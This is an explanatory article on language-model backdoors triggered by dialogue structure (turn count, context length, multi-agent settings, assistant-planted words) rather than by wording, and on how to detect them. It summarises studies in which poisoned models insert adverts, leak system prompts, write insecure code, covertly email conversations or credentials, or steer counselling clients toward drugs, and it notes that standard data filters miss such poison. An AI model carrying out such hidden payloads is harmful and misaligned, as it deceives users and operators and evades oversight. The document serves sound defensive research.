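# Detecting hidden behaviours triggered by dialogue structure rather than words

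## What a dialogue-structure trigger is

A dialogue-structure trigger, or structural trigger, is a condition on the form of a conversation that switches on a hidden behaviour in a language model. The condition may be the number of exchanges so far, the length of the conversation, the order of the messages or the role of the speaker. It does not depend on the wording, so searching the messages for suspicious phrases will not find it. One candidate remedy is a stateful detector, borrowed from network security, which uses information from earlier events to judge the present one.

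A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is the payload. Most research on backdoors in language models has dealt with content triggers, which consist of words, style or meaning in the text.

### An invented example

Suppose a travel company wants an assistant for its customers. It fine-tunes an open model, meaning it continues the model's training on a few thousand of its own conversations. Somebody with access to that training also teaches the model one extra behaviour.

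A customer opens a chat and asks about trains from Lyon to Turin, then about luggage, hotels near the station, and whether one of the hotels takes dogs. The assistant answers the first eight questions well. The ninth question is about breakfast. The assistant answers it but adds a sentence recommending a particular brand of travel insurance, and it repeats the recommendation in every later reply. The breakfast question has nothing to do with insurance, and if the customer had opened the chat with it, the reply would not have included the recommendation.

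The recommendation is the payload, and the trigger is a turn index (the number of the current exchange, counted from the start) of nine or more.

Whoever planted the advert carried out a poisoning attack, which is the term NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses for attacks at the training stage. NIST lists the data, labels, model and source code among the things such an attacker may control. In data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the training set, and a few can be enough. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents could backdoor both a 600-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger one trained on more than 20 times as much data. Anthropic, a partner in that work, describes the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes payloads, so the figure may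 not apply to triggers based on dialogue structure.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the stored training conversations. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) did this by tampering with the code that computes the training loss, the score that fine-tuning tries to lower. Their backdoor was much like the one in the example.

### How a conversation becomes one token sequence

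A chat application represents a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system for the operator's standing instructions) and some text. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, rather than taking in a list. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that this is still true of models fine-tuned for chat.

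The chat template is the code that turns the list into the sequence. It goes through the messages in order and writes marks around each text to show who is speaking and where the turn begins or ends. After the last user message, it may add the mark that opens an assistant turn, so the model writes a reply instead of continuing the user's message. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as a single flat token sequence. For open models, the template is usually a short script in the configuration of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

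The marks differ between models, even those with the same ancestor. Hugging Face describes two chat models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one of which wraps each user message in a pair of instruction marks, while the other puts a speaker-role tag before every message. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists separate opening and closing marks for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and notes that Gemma's template has no place for a system message. A checker who uses the wrong template may therefore be testing the model under different conditions from those in deployment.

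When the travel assistant is about to write its ninth reply, its input contains nine user messages and eight earlier replies, plus the system message if there is one. Not counting the system message, that is seventeen messages, or 2t − 1 at turn t. The number nine doesn't appear anywhere in the input. Lu and colleagues state that chat models receive no turn index and that the trigger in their paper depends on cues from the template.

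They also tested which cues matter. When they replaced the role names with generic labels but kept the rest of the template, the payload still appeared on 86% to nearly 100% of the triggered turns, depending on the model. When they rewrote conversations in a foreign format, with other delimiters and message boundaries, the average rate fell to 4.6%. The models had apparently learned the overall layout and did not need any single label. However, applying the foreign format throughout also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by almost half, so the payload may have appeared less often partly because the format confused the models.

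Research on a different task suggests how a model might keep such a count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model needs the number of characters since the last line break, which the input never states. A linear readout from an early layer recovered that number almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), and when the researchers overwrote the internal count, the model broke the line in a different place. The study did not look at dialogue, but counting nine turns with conspicuous markers seems, if anything, easier than counting characters.

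### How the model registers length

The model gets information about context length, the number of tokens it reads before it replies, through a different mechanism called positional encoding, which marks each token with its place in the sequence. Designers add this encoding because attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others, does not account for order by itself. Without it, attention could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

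Many open models use rotary position encoding. As the research group EleutherAI explained in 2021, this method splits the vector for a token into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The arrow for a token at position m turns by mθ, and the arrow for a token at position n turns by nθ. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the angle between their arrows, and the encoding contributes only (m − n)θ to that angle. This contribution depends on the distance between the tokens, not their absolute positions, so moving both tokens 100 places along doesn't change it.

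This does not hide the length of the input, because the last token can still attend to the first, and the distance between them grows with the input. In a text of 60 tokens, no two tokens are more than 59 places apart.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether a length trigger uses this distance. Their backdoored Gemma-3-4B gives a chosen label to any news text of 90 tokens or more. They gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. When they added 40 or 80 to every number, the model still gave the chosen label 24.2% of the time, which is how often that label was correct. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding 50 padding tokens that attention ignores had no effect. So the backdoor responded to how far apart the attended tokens appeared to be rather than to the physical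 length of the input.

Some information about absolute position also reaches the model. In the usual design, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and its attention weights are normalised to add up to one. The normalising sum has one term at the first position, two at the second and so on, which is enough to distinguish early positions from later ones. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces part of the effect to this sum and the rest to the model's running internal state, where the first token leaves a fixed pattern that later layers read. The effect is concentrated in the first five tokens and is small after about 25, so it is unlikely to explain a trigger set at several hundred tokens. Relative distance is a better candidate there.

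### The general form

Let D_t be the history that the model has before it writes reply t: all earlier messages and replies, and the user's latest message, u_t. Lu and colleagues describe a backdoored model f with two functions. The function g(D_t) equals 1 if the trigger holds and 0 if it does not. The function r(D_t) gives the payload. Then:

f(D_t) ≈ r(D_t) when g(D_t) = 1, and f(D_t) ≈ f_clean(D_t) when g(D_t) = 0,

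where f_clean is the same model without the backdoor. Because r takes the history as its input, the payload need not be a fixed sentence. It can be a poorer answer to whatever the user has just asked.

All the difference between a content trigger and a structural one lies in g.

| Trigger | g(D_t) = 1 when | What one must know to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | u_t contains a chosen word | the latest message |
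| Turn | t ≥ 9 | the number of exchanges so far |
| Length | L ≥ τ | the token count of the whole input |
| Turn and word | t ≥ 9 and u_t contains a chosen word | the latest message and the number of exchanges |

Here L is the context length and τ (tau) is a threshold that the attacker picks. A length trigger can also fire within a range of lengths or at one exact length, and a turn trigger can fire on any set of turns, such as every third turn.

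Turn number and input length usually rise together, but they are separate conditions. Nine short exchanges may use fewer tokens than two long ones. Lu and colleagues checked this on one model by giving it ninth-turn inputs whose average length ranged from about 1,800 to 3,900 tokens. The payload appeared at nearly the same high rate throughout that range, but almost never appeared with eighth-turn inputs of about 3,800 tokens.

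A trigger can span several turns without being structural. Some earlier attacks scatter the parts of a trigger phrase over a conversation. A detector needs memory to put them together, but it is still searching for words, and g still depends on those words.

The definition uses ≈ because a model learns only an approximation to g. For length, this makes the threshold gradual. Wen and colleagues trained one model to reveal its system prompt at 64 tokens or more, but it did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. They attribute this to rotary encoding, which makes neighbouring positions hard for the model to distinguish. This helps testers slightly, since a test that falls a few tokens short of the threshold may still detect the behaviour.

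### Three rates

The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the payload appears. The clean rate is the share of untriggered turns in which it does not appear.

Suppose we test a model whose trigger is t ≥ 9 in 100 conversations, each twelve turns long. Turns nine to twelve supply 400 triggered turns, and turns one to eight supply 800 untriggered ones. If the advert appears in 388 of the 400 triggered turns, the attack success rate is 388/400, or 97%. If it also appears in 4 of the 800 untriggered turns, the clean rate is 796/800, or 99.5%.

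The false-alarm rate, which describes a detector rather than a model, is the share of normal cases that the detector flags. A detector that flags 20 out of 1,000 ordinary conversations has a rate of 2%. Even a rate this low can produce more false alarms than correct ones when few conversations contain the payload. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a service handles 10,000 conversations a day, 200 of them contain the payload, and the detector catches 180 of those. It will also flag 2% of the other 9,800, or 196, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

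The attack success rate means little without a clean model's rate for comparison. In one of the classification tests by Wen and colleagues, a clean model gave the attacker's chosen label on 25% of the triggered inputs. The clean rate measures only whether the payload is absent, and a reply without an advert can still be worse than it would have been without the backdoor. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 grade the untriggered replies as well.

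Their average clean rate of 99.96% means about one stray payload in every 2,500 untriggered turns. A checker who never takes a conversation past the eighth turn can therefore run a great many tests before seeing a payload.

### Who meets the condition

Wen and colleagues distinguish two situations that much of the earlier literature conflates. In the first, the attacker or an accomplice uses the deployed model and deliberately meets the trigger condition, for instance by writing a request of exactly the right length. The victim is the company that runs the model, which may have its system prompt exposed. In the second, an ordinary user talks long enough for the conversation to pass the threshold, and the model produces the payload, such as an advert or a tool call that emails the conversation to a stranger. Both the user and the company are then victims.

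Content triggers rarely work in the second way, and attackers usually do not want them to. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of word-triggered backdoors, requires a trigger word to be rare in benign conversation so that the backdoor does not fire by accident. A word like "the" would fail this requirement because it occurs in 93% to 99.5% of exchanges in the study's three collections of conversations. An attacker who uses a turn or length threshold may instead want one that customers reach often and testers seldom reach.

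If ordinary users set off the backdoor, the service's records will contain many affected conversations that all change character at about the same point, so comparing conversations may reveal the pattern. An attacker who acts alone may leave only a handful of cases among millions. Adding a secret word to the structural condition also makes cases rare, because few ordinary users will meet both conditions.

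### Why a single message gives nothing away

Return to the question about breakfast. Asked at turn two, it gets a clean answer; asked at turn nine, it gets an advert. The text is the same on both occasions. Any filter that looks only at the text of the latest message must return the same verdict both times, so it cannot separate the triggered case from the untriggered one, however sophisticated it is. The same goes for rephrasing the message or deleting odd words from it, which are standard precautions against content triggers. After either treatment, turn nine is still turn nine. (Deleting words can disarm a length trigger by accident, if it brings the input back under the threshold.)

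The argument applies only to the user's message. The reply may reveal the backdoor, as when an answer about breakfast contains an insurance advert. Other payloads are harder to spot. Lu and colleagues tried a variant in which the model's answers shrank to a single sentence from the ninth turn onward. Each answer was relevant and fluent but less informative than it should have been, and a reader who saw only one could assume the model was terse. Comparing the answers with earlier turns, or with what a clean model would have written, reveals the change.

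A combined trigger can also mislead a tester who guesses the secret word. Typing the word into a fresh chat will produce a normal answer, so the tester may wrongly rule it out.

### What a checker may have access to

Someone with the training data and code can look for the backdoor where the attacker inserted it. The data alone is not enough, because Lu and colleagues inserted their backdoor without changing the stored data. The chat template is also worth inspecting, since it produces the markers that a turn trigger depends on.

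Many checkers can only send queries and read the replies. NIST, writing about attackers, calls this black-box access and distinguishes interfaces that return the model's confidence scores from those that return only its final output. Scores can also help defenders by revealing a shift in the model's behaviour before it appears in the text. With query access alone, a tester can check for a structural trigger directly by keeping the request the same and changing the turn at which it appears or the length of the conversation. Longer conversations take more computation and inspection, so a tester with fixed resources who runs them covers fewer cases. Lu and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by placing the trigger deeper in the conversation than testers have the resources to check.

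Deployment logs contain the long, meandering conversations that testers seldom write, but they are useful only if they preserve the structure of the dialogue. If a log stores each message as a separate record, without its turn index, the system prompt or the template version, the checker cannot identify the structural condition that triggered the behaviour.

A checker who has the model's weights can run it privately, read its internal activations, and intervene on it, for example by altering position numbers as Wen and colleagues did. An ordinary chat interface does not allow this. A reference model also helps a great deal. This is a trusted model, often the one from before fine-tuning, whose replies serve as a baseline. The travel company would have both the weights and a reference model, since it did the fine-tuning itself. A business that rents the finished assistant from it could query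 the assistant and read its own logs.

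## Structural triggers demonstrated so far

Researchers have trained backdoors that depend to very different degrees on the form of a conversation. The earliest, from 2024, still need particular words, which the attacker spreads across several messages. In later ones, the assistant writes the trigger word, or the prompt describes a setting without using any fixed phrase. Triggers based on the turn index or the context length need no particular text. The examples below run from most to least dependent on words, and finish with a backdoor whose payload, rather than its trigger, extends over several turns.

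The studies' success rates are not directly comparable because each study measures success differently. One counts replies that resemble a stock refusal, another counts programs with a known security flaw, and another excludes every conversation in which the trigger failed to appear.

### Words and topics spread over several turns

The simplest alternative to a single trigger word is to split the trigger across messages. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses two trigger words in separate user messages. The attacker adds poisoned conversations to a fine-tuning dataset, for instance by posting them on websites that a developer later scrapes. The model then refuses an ordinary request once both words have appeared, while either word alone should have no effect.

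The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data poisoned and three kinds of trigger: rare letter strings, common first names, and strings found by an optimisation program. On Mistral, the complete trigger produced the refusal in 79% to nearly 100% of cases, and one word alone did so in at most 11%. On Llama, one word alone produced the refusal in up to 60% of cases. In one configuration, Llama also refused about a third of ordinary requests, which users would soon notice.

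The trigger is the presence of both words, and their order matters little. When the researchers swapped the two words, Mistral still refused in 70% to nearly 100% of cases. Distance mattered more, as the rate fell to between 12% and 76% when the second word came one user message later than in training. The researchers call the learned pattern invariant to position, which fits the results for swapped words but not those for the added distance.

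In another test, the researchers used the first word twice and left out the second. The model almost never refused when the triggers were names, but it refused in 6% to 76% of cases when they were meaningless strings. With these strings, it had partly learned to count them instead of recognising the particular pair. So an attacker who wants a backdoor triggered only by a pair of words can end up with one that also responds to their spacing or number.

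A split trigger can also consist of topics. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, considered organisations that adopt a chat model a third party may have poisoned. Their backdoored model refuses a harmful question on one subject, such as robbery, but answers a later harmful question about drugs because both subjects have now come up. In another version, the earlier subject is harmless (banks) and only the last one is harmful. On Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time (the published version, Yang, Hao and Lin, 2025, gives the same figure), and the rate stayed above 60% after further safety training. No single word reveals this trigger, but a filter that classifies each message by subject would register both subjects.

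In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, also from 2024, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues put an interjection such as "haha", or an unusual punctuation mark, in every user message. Their attacker publishes poisoned dialogues where developers are likely to collect them, then types the interjections into the finished chatbot. The payload is a sentence inviting the user to visit a spam link. With 2% of the training data poisoned, they report success rates of at least 96% on four models. These models had 125 million to 350 million parameters, which was small even for 2024.

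Repeating the trigger across turns helped punctuation marks more than interjections. Six interjections averaged a 99.5% success rate when they appeared in every user message and 97.4% when they appeared in only one. Punctuation marks were less effective in a single message but reached 100% when every user message contained one. The researchers counted a conversation as a success if the link appeared in any reply, so the payload had several chances to appear.

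### A word in the assistant's own reply

The 2024 attacks put the trigger text in the user's messages, whereas *The Model Plants the Trigger* puts it in the assistant's, so the user never types it. The user first asks an innocent question, such as one about volcanoes or unused bank accounts, whose natural answer contains a certain word ("dormant" in the main experiments). Once the word is in the conversation history, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

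The attacker must place examples in the fine-tuning data and later hold the conversation or have an accomplice hold it. An ordinary user would seldom set off this backdoor by accident, because "Dormant" occurs in only 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three large collections of conversations, and the user would also have to follow it with a harmful request.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and a model they list only as DeepSeek-R1. When they poisoned 5% of 1,000 training conversations, the success rate ranged from 84% to 100%. Two other trigger words gave rates between 73% and 100%, depending on the model and the amount of poisoning.

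These percentages cover only conversations in which the word appeared. At 5% poisoning, it appeared in 22% to 60% of cases in the main test. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56% of all attempts. The researchers deliberately chose varied questions because they also needed conversations without the word for comparison. When they picked five good questions by hand, the word appeared in all 200 trials on every model. A determined attacker would therefore come close to the higher success rates, those for conversations containing the word.

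In the comparison conversations, one model, Gemma with 5% poisoning, refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary first exchange. It refused only 83% after a question that was meant to bring out the word but didn't. It may have learned to react partly to the kind of question.

The model reacts to the word in an assistant reply, but none of the three test sets puts it in a user's message, so it is also unclear whether the model would ignore it there. If the model reacted in both cases, this would be a content trigger in an unusual place. Every test conversation had two turns, so it is unknown whether the word still works after several intervening exchanges.

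### A setting described in the prompt

A model can also misbehave based on what it infers about its situation. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a model to write insecure code when it appears to be one of several cooperating AI agents. "Topology" here means how the agents are arranged, such as a single assistant answering a person directly or several agents passing work to one another. The attacker controls the fine-tuning. The payload is one well-known security flaw, such as a password written into the code, in a program that otherwise works.

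The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and 18 short programming tasks that were absent from its training data. The text of each task stayed the same while the description around it changed between single-agent and multi-agent. None of the 108 programs in each single-agent condition contained the flaw, compared with 96% to 100% in the multi-agent conditions. An independent but less sensitive code scanner found flaws in about 67% of the multi-agent programs and none of the single-agent ones. Before fine-tuning, the model produced almost no flaws under either description.

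Wang and Mannby also checked two simpler explanations. The model might have been reacting to vocabulary, so they wrote a single-agent prompt full of multi-agent jargon, which produced no flaws. Or it might have been misbehaving whenever it expected no supervision, so they added a promise that a person would review the code. With that promise, 105 of 108 programs written in the multi-agent setting still contained a flaw, while a single agent without it wrote no flawed programs.

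The model also responded to signs of a multi-agent system that were absent from its training, such as a message queue or earlier code changes by bots. When trained on nine kinds of sign, it inserted flaws in 98% of these new cases, compared with 19% for a model trained on only three. The nine-kind training set was also larger, so quantity may explain part of the gap. Either way, a checker cannot list every phrase that would activate the model trained on nine kinds.

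This trigger is structural in that it concerns the setting, but the model learns about the setting from a text description in the prompt. Anyone who reads the prompt can see this description, but it arouses no suspicion because genuine multi-agent systems contain such descriptions too. Wang and Mannby did not run a live multi-agent system, so it is not yet known whether the model would react to real messages and file changes from other agents without a description.

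Other agent backdoors respond to facts about the user or the environment. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers based on the user's city, network address, language or level of formality. These are closer to content triggers than to structural ones, because the city and address appear as text in the prompt and the language is the one the request is written in.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes another, called SilentCall, which activates when the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, the agent makes a second tool call alongside the legitimate one to send credentials to the attacker. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests without mentioning it in the visible reply. Like a turn threshold, the date is reached without anyone deliberately triggering the behaviour, and tests run with an earlier date don't reveal it.

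An agent's work also has a structure, a sequence of plans, tool calls and results. An attacker might in principle use the order of those actions as a trigger. In a related study, *BackdoorAgent* (2026) inserts triggers into an agent's planning, memory or tool use and tracks them through later steps. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks. The study does not establish whether a model can learn to misbehave in response to the order of actions alone, such as a search followed by two file edits.

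### Turn index

A pure turn trigger needs no text cue. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the attacker who compromises the loss code may be an insider, a contractor or a supplier of training software. The attacker does not alter the original pretrained weights and does nothing further once the model is in use.

In the main version of the attack, the model behaves normally for eight turns, then answers every message from the ninth turn onward with the same sentence. The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in conversations of 2 to 15 turns. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered turns on which the payload appeared, averaged 98.10% and ranged from 96.04% for Llama to 99.43% for DeepSeek. The clean rate averaged 99.96%. These figures come from the revised paper. The first version, from January 2026, reported different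 ones, so other accounts of the attack may not match.

Most conversations in the training collection were short, and the researchers made longer ones by joining compatible pieces. Real conversations may develop differently, so their test on two other collections is important. Without further training, the average attack success rate on those collections fell to 91.73% and the clean rate to 98.95%. That clean rate means about one stray payload in every 95 untriggered turns, compared with one in 2,500 on conversations like the training data. A tester whose conversations differ from the training data therefore has a somewhat better chance of seeing the payload before the ninth turn.

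The backdoor had a modest effect on ordinary performance. Lu and colleagues report that the models kept 97.78% of their usefulness, averaged across two tests. Scores on a general-knowledge test rose slightly, to 100.89% of the clean models' level, while scores on a benchmark of multi-turn conversation fell to 94.67%. A company that checked its fine-tuned model only with single questions would not see this drop.

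They also trained three variants:

- **Degraded answers.** When the payload is an answer cut down to one sentence, there is no fixed text to look for, so the researchers had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Triggered replies scored between 4.6 and 5.1, which was 1.9 to 3.3 points below the clean models. On earlier turns the scores stayed within about 0.4 points of the clean models'.
- **Turn and word together.** The payload appears only if the conversation has reached the ninth turn and the latest message contains a rare letter string. The success rate was between 95.64% and 98.71%, with clean rates of at least 99.98%.
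- **Periodic triggers.** The payload appears every second, third or fourth turn. The paper leaves the detailed results to a supplement.

Unlike a late threshold, a periodic trigger would activate within the first few turns, so even a short conversation would reach it. But the behaviour would come and go, and a tester who sees one bad reply followed by a good one may put it down to chance.

### Context length

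The attacker in the study by Wen and colleagues needs less access. It is enough to supply a small part of the fine-tuning data and to be able to estimate how many tokens an input will contain. The attacker controls neither the training process nor the deployment. The researchers tested three conditions on the context length L:

- threshold: L ≥ τ
- band: τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂
- exact length: L = τ

A length threshold lets ordinary conversations trigger the behaviour. An exact length suits an attacker who will write the triggering input, and a range of lengths gives that attacker some of the same control without requiring an exact token count.

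In the basic test, the model sorts news articles by topic, and the payload is one fixed topic label. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini gave that label on every triggered input under all three conditions. Gemma-3-4B did so on 96.88% of inputs with an exact length and 99.49% with a threshold. The success rate stayed close to 100% for Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. On two other tasks, one about logical relations between sentences and one about general knowledge, the success rate was above 99%, but the hidden behaviour lowered the general-knowledge model's accuracy on untriggered questions by about 5.6 percentage points.

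Ninety poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91.43%, with a reported spread of ±8.49 points. When about 5% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was close to 100%.

Real training data also contains long inputs with correct answers, which teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. To test their effect, the researchers added 100 clean examples that met the length condition. The threshold backdoor, which ordinary users are most likely to trigger, was the hardest to disrupt this way. It still succeeded 94.90% of the time, compared with 86.71% for the band and 78.12% for the exact length.

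Exact-length triggers also have a gradual boundary. They sometimes fire when the input is one token too short or too long, much as the system-prompt backdoor begins to fire a few tokens below its threshold. The test of that backdoor used system prompts that were new to the model. The model also copied out prompts made of random characters, though less accurately, which shows that it had learned to reveal whatever prompt it was currently using.

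For an ordinary user, the most serious payload is a tool call that emails the conversation to someone else. The researchers simulated benign conversations that grew over many turns and recorded how often the call appeared.

| Conversation length | Trials | Tool call appeared | Call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
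| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The increase is clear, but the exact rates are uncertain. The longest group had only 32 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its 78% rate runs from about 61% to 89%. The middle group's 37% rate pools conversations across a 200-token range, which may include lengths on both sides of the learned boundary. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens to decide whether a call contained the conversation. Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and an actual leak would also require software that carries out the call without asking anyone.

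They also combined length with a trigger word. At first the model relied too heavily on the word and began to produce the payload in inputs that were still too short. After a change to the training mixture, its payload rate stayed near the clean model's until the input reached the threshold, and the boundary became much sharper. Typing the right word into a short chat may therefore expose a badly trained combined backdoor, but not a well-trained one.

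All these lengths are short for deployed assistants. A long paragraph can exceed the news classifier's 90 tokens. It is an open question whether a model could learn a threshold of, say, 20,000 tokens as reliably, and how wide the gradual region around it would be.

### Payloads that develop over several turns

The payloads described so far take effect within a single reply, even if they appear again in later ones. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, created payloads that extend over a conversation. The trigger is an ordinary content trigger, a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", in a chat with a counselling assistant. Two attackers contribute to the training data together, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. Later, a real client types the phrase without knowing it is a trigger.

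The model then steers the client towards medication. In the simplest version, it names an antidepressant in its next reply. A three-stage version first offers comfort, then moves to treatment in general, and finally names a drug. An open-ended version keeps steering for up to 15 replies, whatever the client answers. Xia and colleagues tested each version on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with two Chinese counselling datasets.

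| Payload | Success with 100 poisoned dialogues | Success with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 8–19% | 82–92% |
| Three stages | 2–19% | 57–66% |
| Open-ended steering | 28–38% | 75–93% |

The three-stage rates are lower partly because a conversation counts only if every stage goes as planned. The open-ended rates instead measure the share of all replies that guide the client towards assessment, therapy or medication. A good counsellor often does this too, so the raw percentage is weak evidence about the backdoor.

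As a baseline, the researchers gave a clean model the same conversation histories and collected its next reply at each step. With histories from the models trained on 500 poisoned dialogues, the clean model steered towards treatment in 43% to 67% of its replies, partly because the backdoored models had often already raised the subject. The backdoor added another 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

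The difference between the backdoored and clean models was usually largest soon after the trigger. For Llama on one dataset, it averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 points over the last five. The gap narrowed because the clean model steered more often as treatment became an established subject, not because the backdoored model steered less. A comparison made only late in the conversation might miss a backdoor that had already changed the conversation's direction.

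The method also worked outside counselling. In a test with a mathematics tutor, the trigger made the model endorse a pupil's wrong solution. It succeeded in 98.68% of cases with the immediate and three-stage versions, and in 59.21% with an open-ended version lasting five turns.

### Models and evidence from outside the laboratory

The turn, length and multi-agent experiments all used open-weight models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about the larger models behind the main commercial assistants. Size did not protect against a length trigger within that range, as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma was as vulnerable as the smaller models, but extrapolating much further would be a guess.

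The researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves. Wen and colleagues say they did not evaluate any deployed commercial system. Wang and Mannby caution that their results do not establish that any deployed system is compromised or that the behaviour arises naturally. The studies show that attackers with realistic access to data or code could train such backdoors, but they do not estimate how often anyone has done so in a real product.

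The table below compares what an observer could see. Onset is sudden if the payload goes from rare to common in one step, as it does between the eighth and ninth turns in Lu and colleagues' main experiment. It is gradual if the payload becomes more frequent over a range of lengths, or if its effect builds over several replies.

| Trigger | Visible text cue | Who causes activation | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
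| Two words or topics in different turns | Yes, in the user's messages | The attacker, or a user who happens to mention both | Sudden, once both have appeared |
| Interjection in every user message | Yes, in the user's messages | The attacker, or a user who writes that way | Sudden |
| Word in an earlier assistant reply | Yes, in the assistant's reply | The attacker, by asking a suitable question | Sudden, at the next harmful request |
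| Multi-agent setting | Yes, but with no fixed wording | Whoever uses the model in such a system | Sudden |
| Turn index | None | Any user who continues long enough | Sudden |
| Context length above a threshold | None | Any user whose conversation grows long enough, or the attacker | Gradual |
| Exact length or band of lengths | None | Mainly the attacker | Gradual on both sides |
| Turn index and a word | The word only | Mainly the attacker | Sudden, when both conditions hold |
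| Context length and a word | The word only | Mainly the attacker | Sudden at the length threshold if the model is trained for it, otherwise gradual |
| Phrase that starts a course of steering | Yes, in one user message | An ordinary user | Immediate or gradual, depending on the payload |

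## Checking the training data, training code and chat template

The travel company can look for a backdoor before its assistant answers any customers. It has the training conversations, the training code and the chat template. An attacker may have tampered with only one of these, so finding nothing wrong with the conversations does not rule out tampering with the code or the template.

### Screening dialogues one at a time

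A developer who accepts conversations from outside can screen each one before adding it to the training set. Xia and colleagues tested three such filters on their poisoned counselling dialogues. Two search for listed words. The Data-Juicer filter has 386 terms and rejects a dialogue if more than 1.7% of its word units match the list. The ChineseWebText 2.0 filter has 1,476 terms and rejects a dialogue that contains more than one distinct listed term per two lines. The third, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, is a language model that judges safety. It reads each assistant reply along with everything before it, and a single "unsafe" verdict rejects the whole dialogue.

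| Payload in the poisoned dialogues | Dialogues | Kept by each word filter | Kept by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drug recommendation | 500 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Three stages | 500 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Open-ended steering | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% |

The researchers used the filters' general-purpose settings, so a rule written for this payload, such as one that flags drug names in a counsellor's replies, might have caught more. The trigger was also a phrase rather than a structural feature such as a turn or a length. But the filters failed because the replies were polite and plausible, and replies in a structurally poisoned dialogue can also be polite and plausible.

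Qwen3Guard missed nearly everything even though it had the whole preceding conversation. More context from the same dialogue would not help detect a structural trigger, because a single dialogue cannot show what condition sets off the behaviour. Suppose the ninth reply in one of the travel company's conversations recommends travel insurance. That conversation alone cannot show that the same recommendation never appears at turn two. The pattern is visible only across many dialogues, including the short ones where the payload is absent.

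Looking for unusual examples may not help either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned records, designed to make a model leak its training data, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics records, then tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge could find them. The best detector, which read only the responses, caught 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned. The judge caught about 4%. The poisoned records were single questions and answers with no structural trigger, but the results show how little an outlier search may find when the poison resembles the rest of the data.

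Reading a random sample can also miss the poisoned examples because an attack may need very few of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, in both initial training and fine-tuning. A larger dataset therefore makes the poison rarer without making it much less effective. If 90 of 100,000 dialogues are poisoned (invented numbers), a person who reads 500 at random has a 36% chance of seeing at least one, and may well find nothing wrong with it.

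### Testing for an association with structure

Alternatively, the checker can treat the corpus as a table with one row per assistant reply. Some columns describe the reply's place in the conversation (its turn index, the number of tokens before it and the order of the preceding roles). Others describe the reply itself, such as its length, its topic and whether it contains a tool call, a refusal or a link. The checker then tests whether any feature of the reply depends on its place in the conversation.

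This invented example is simplified to one row per dialogue. A company has 3,000 dialogues, and 300 of them exceed 700 tokens. It counts the dialogues in which the assistant makes a tool call that nobody requested.

| Dialogue length | Unrequested tool call | No such call | Share with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 700 tokens | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| 700 tokens or fewer | 3 | 2,697 | 0.1% |

Such a call appears in 93 of the 3,000 dialogues (3.1%), a rate that might not attract attention. If the calls were unrelated to length, about 3.1% of the long dialogues, or 9.3, would contain one, but the company found 90. A chi-squared test, which measures the gap between observed and expected counts in all four cells, gives about 803. With no real association, the value would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

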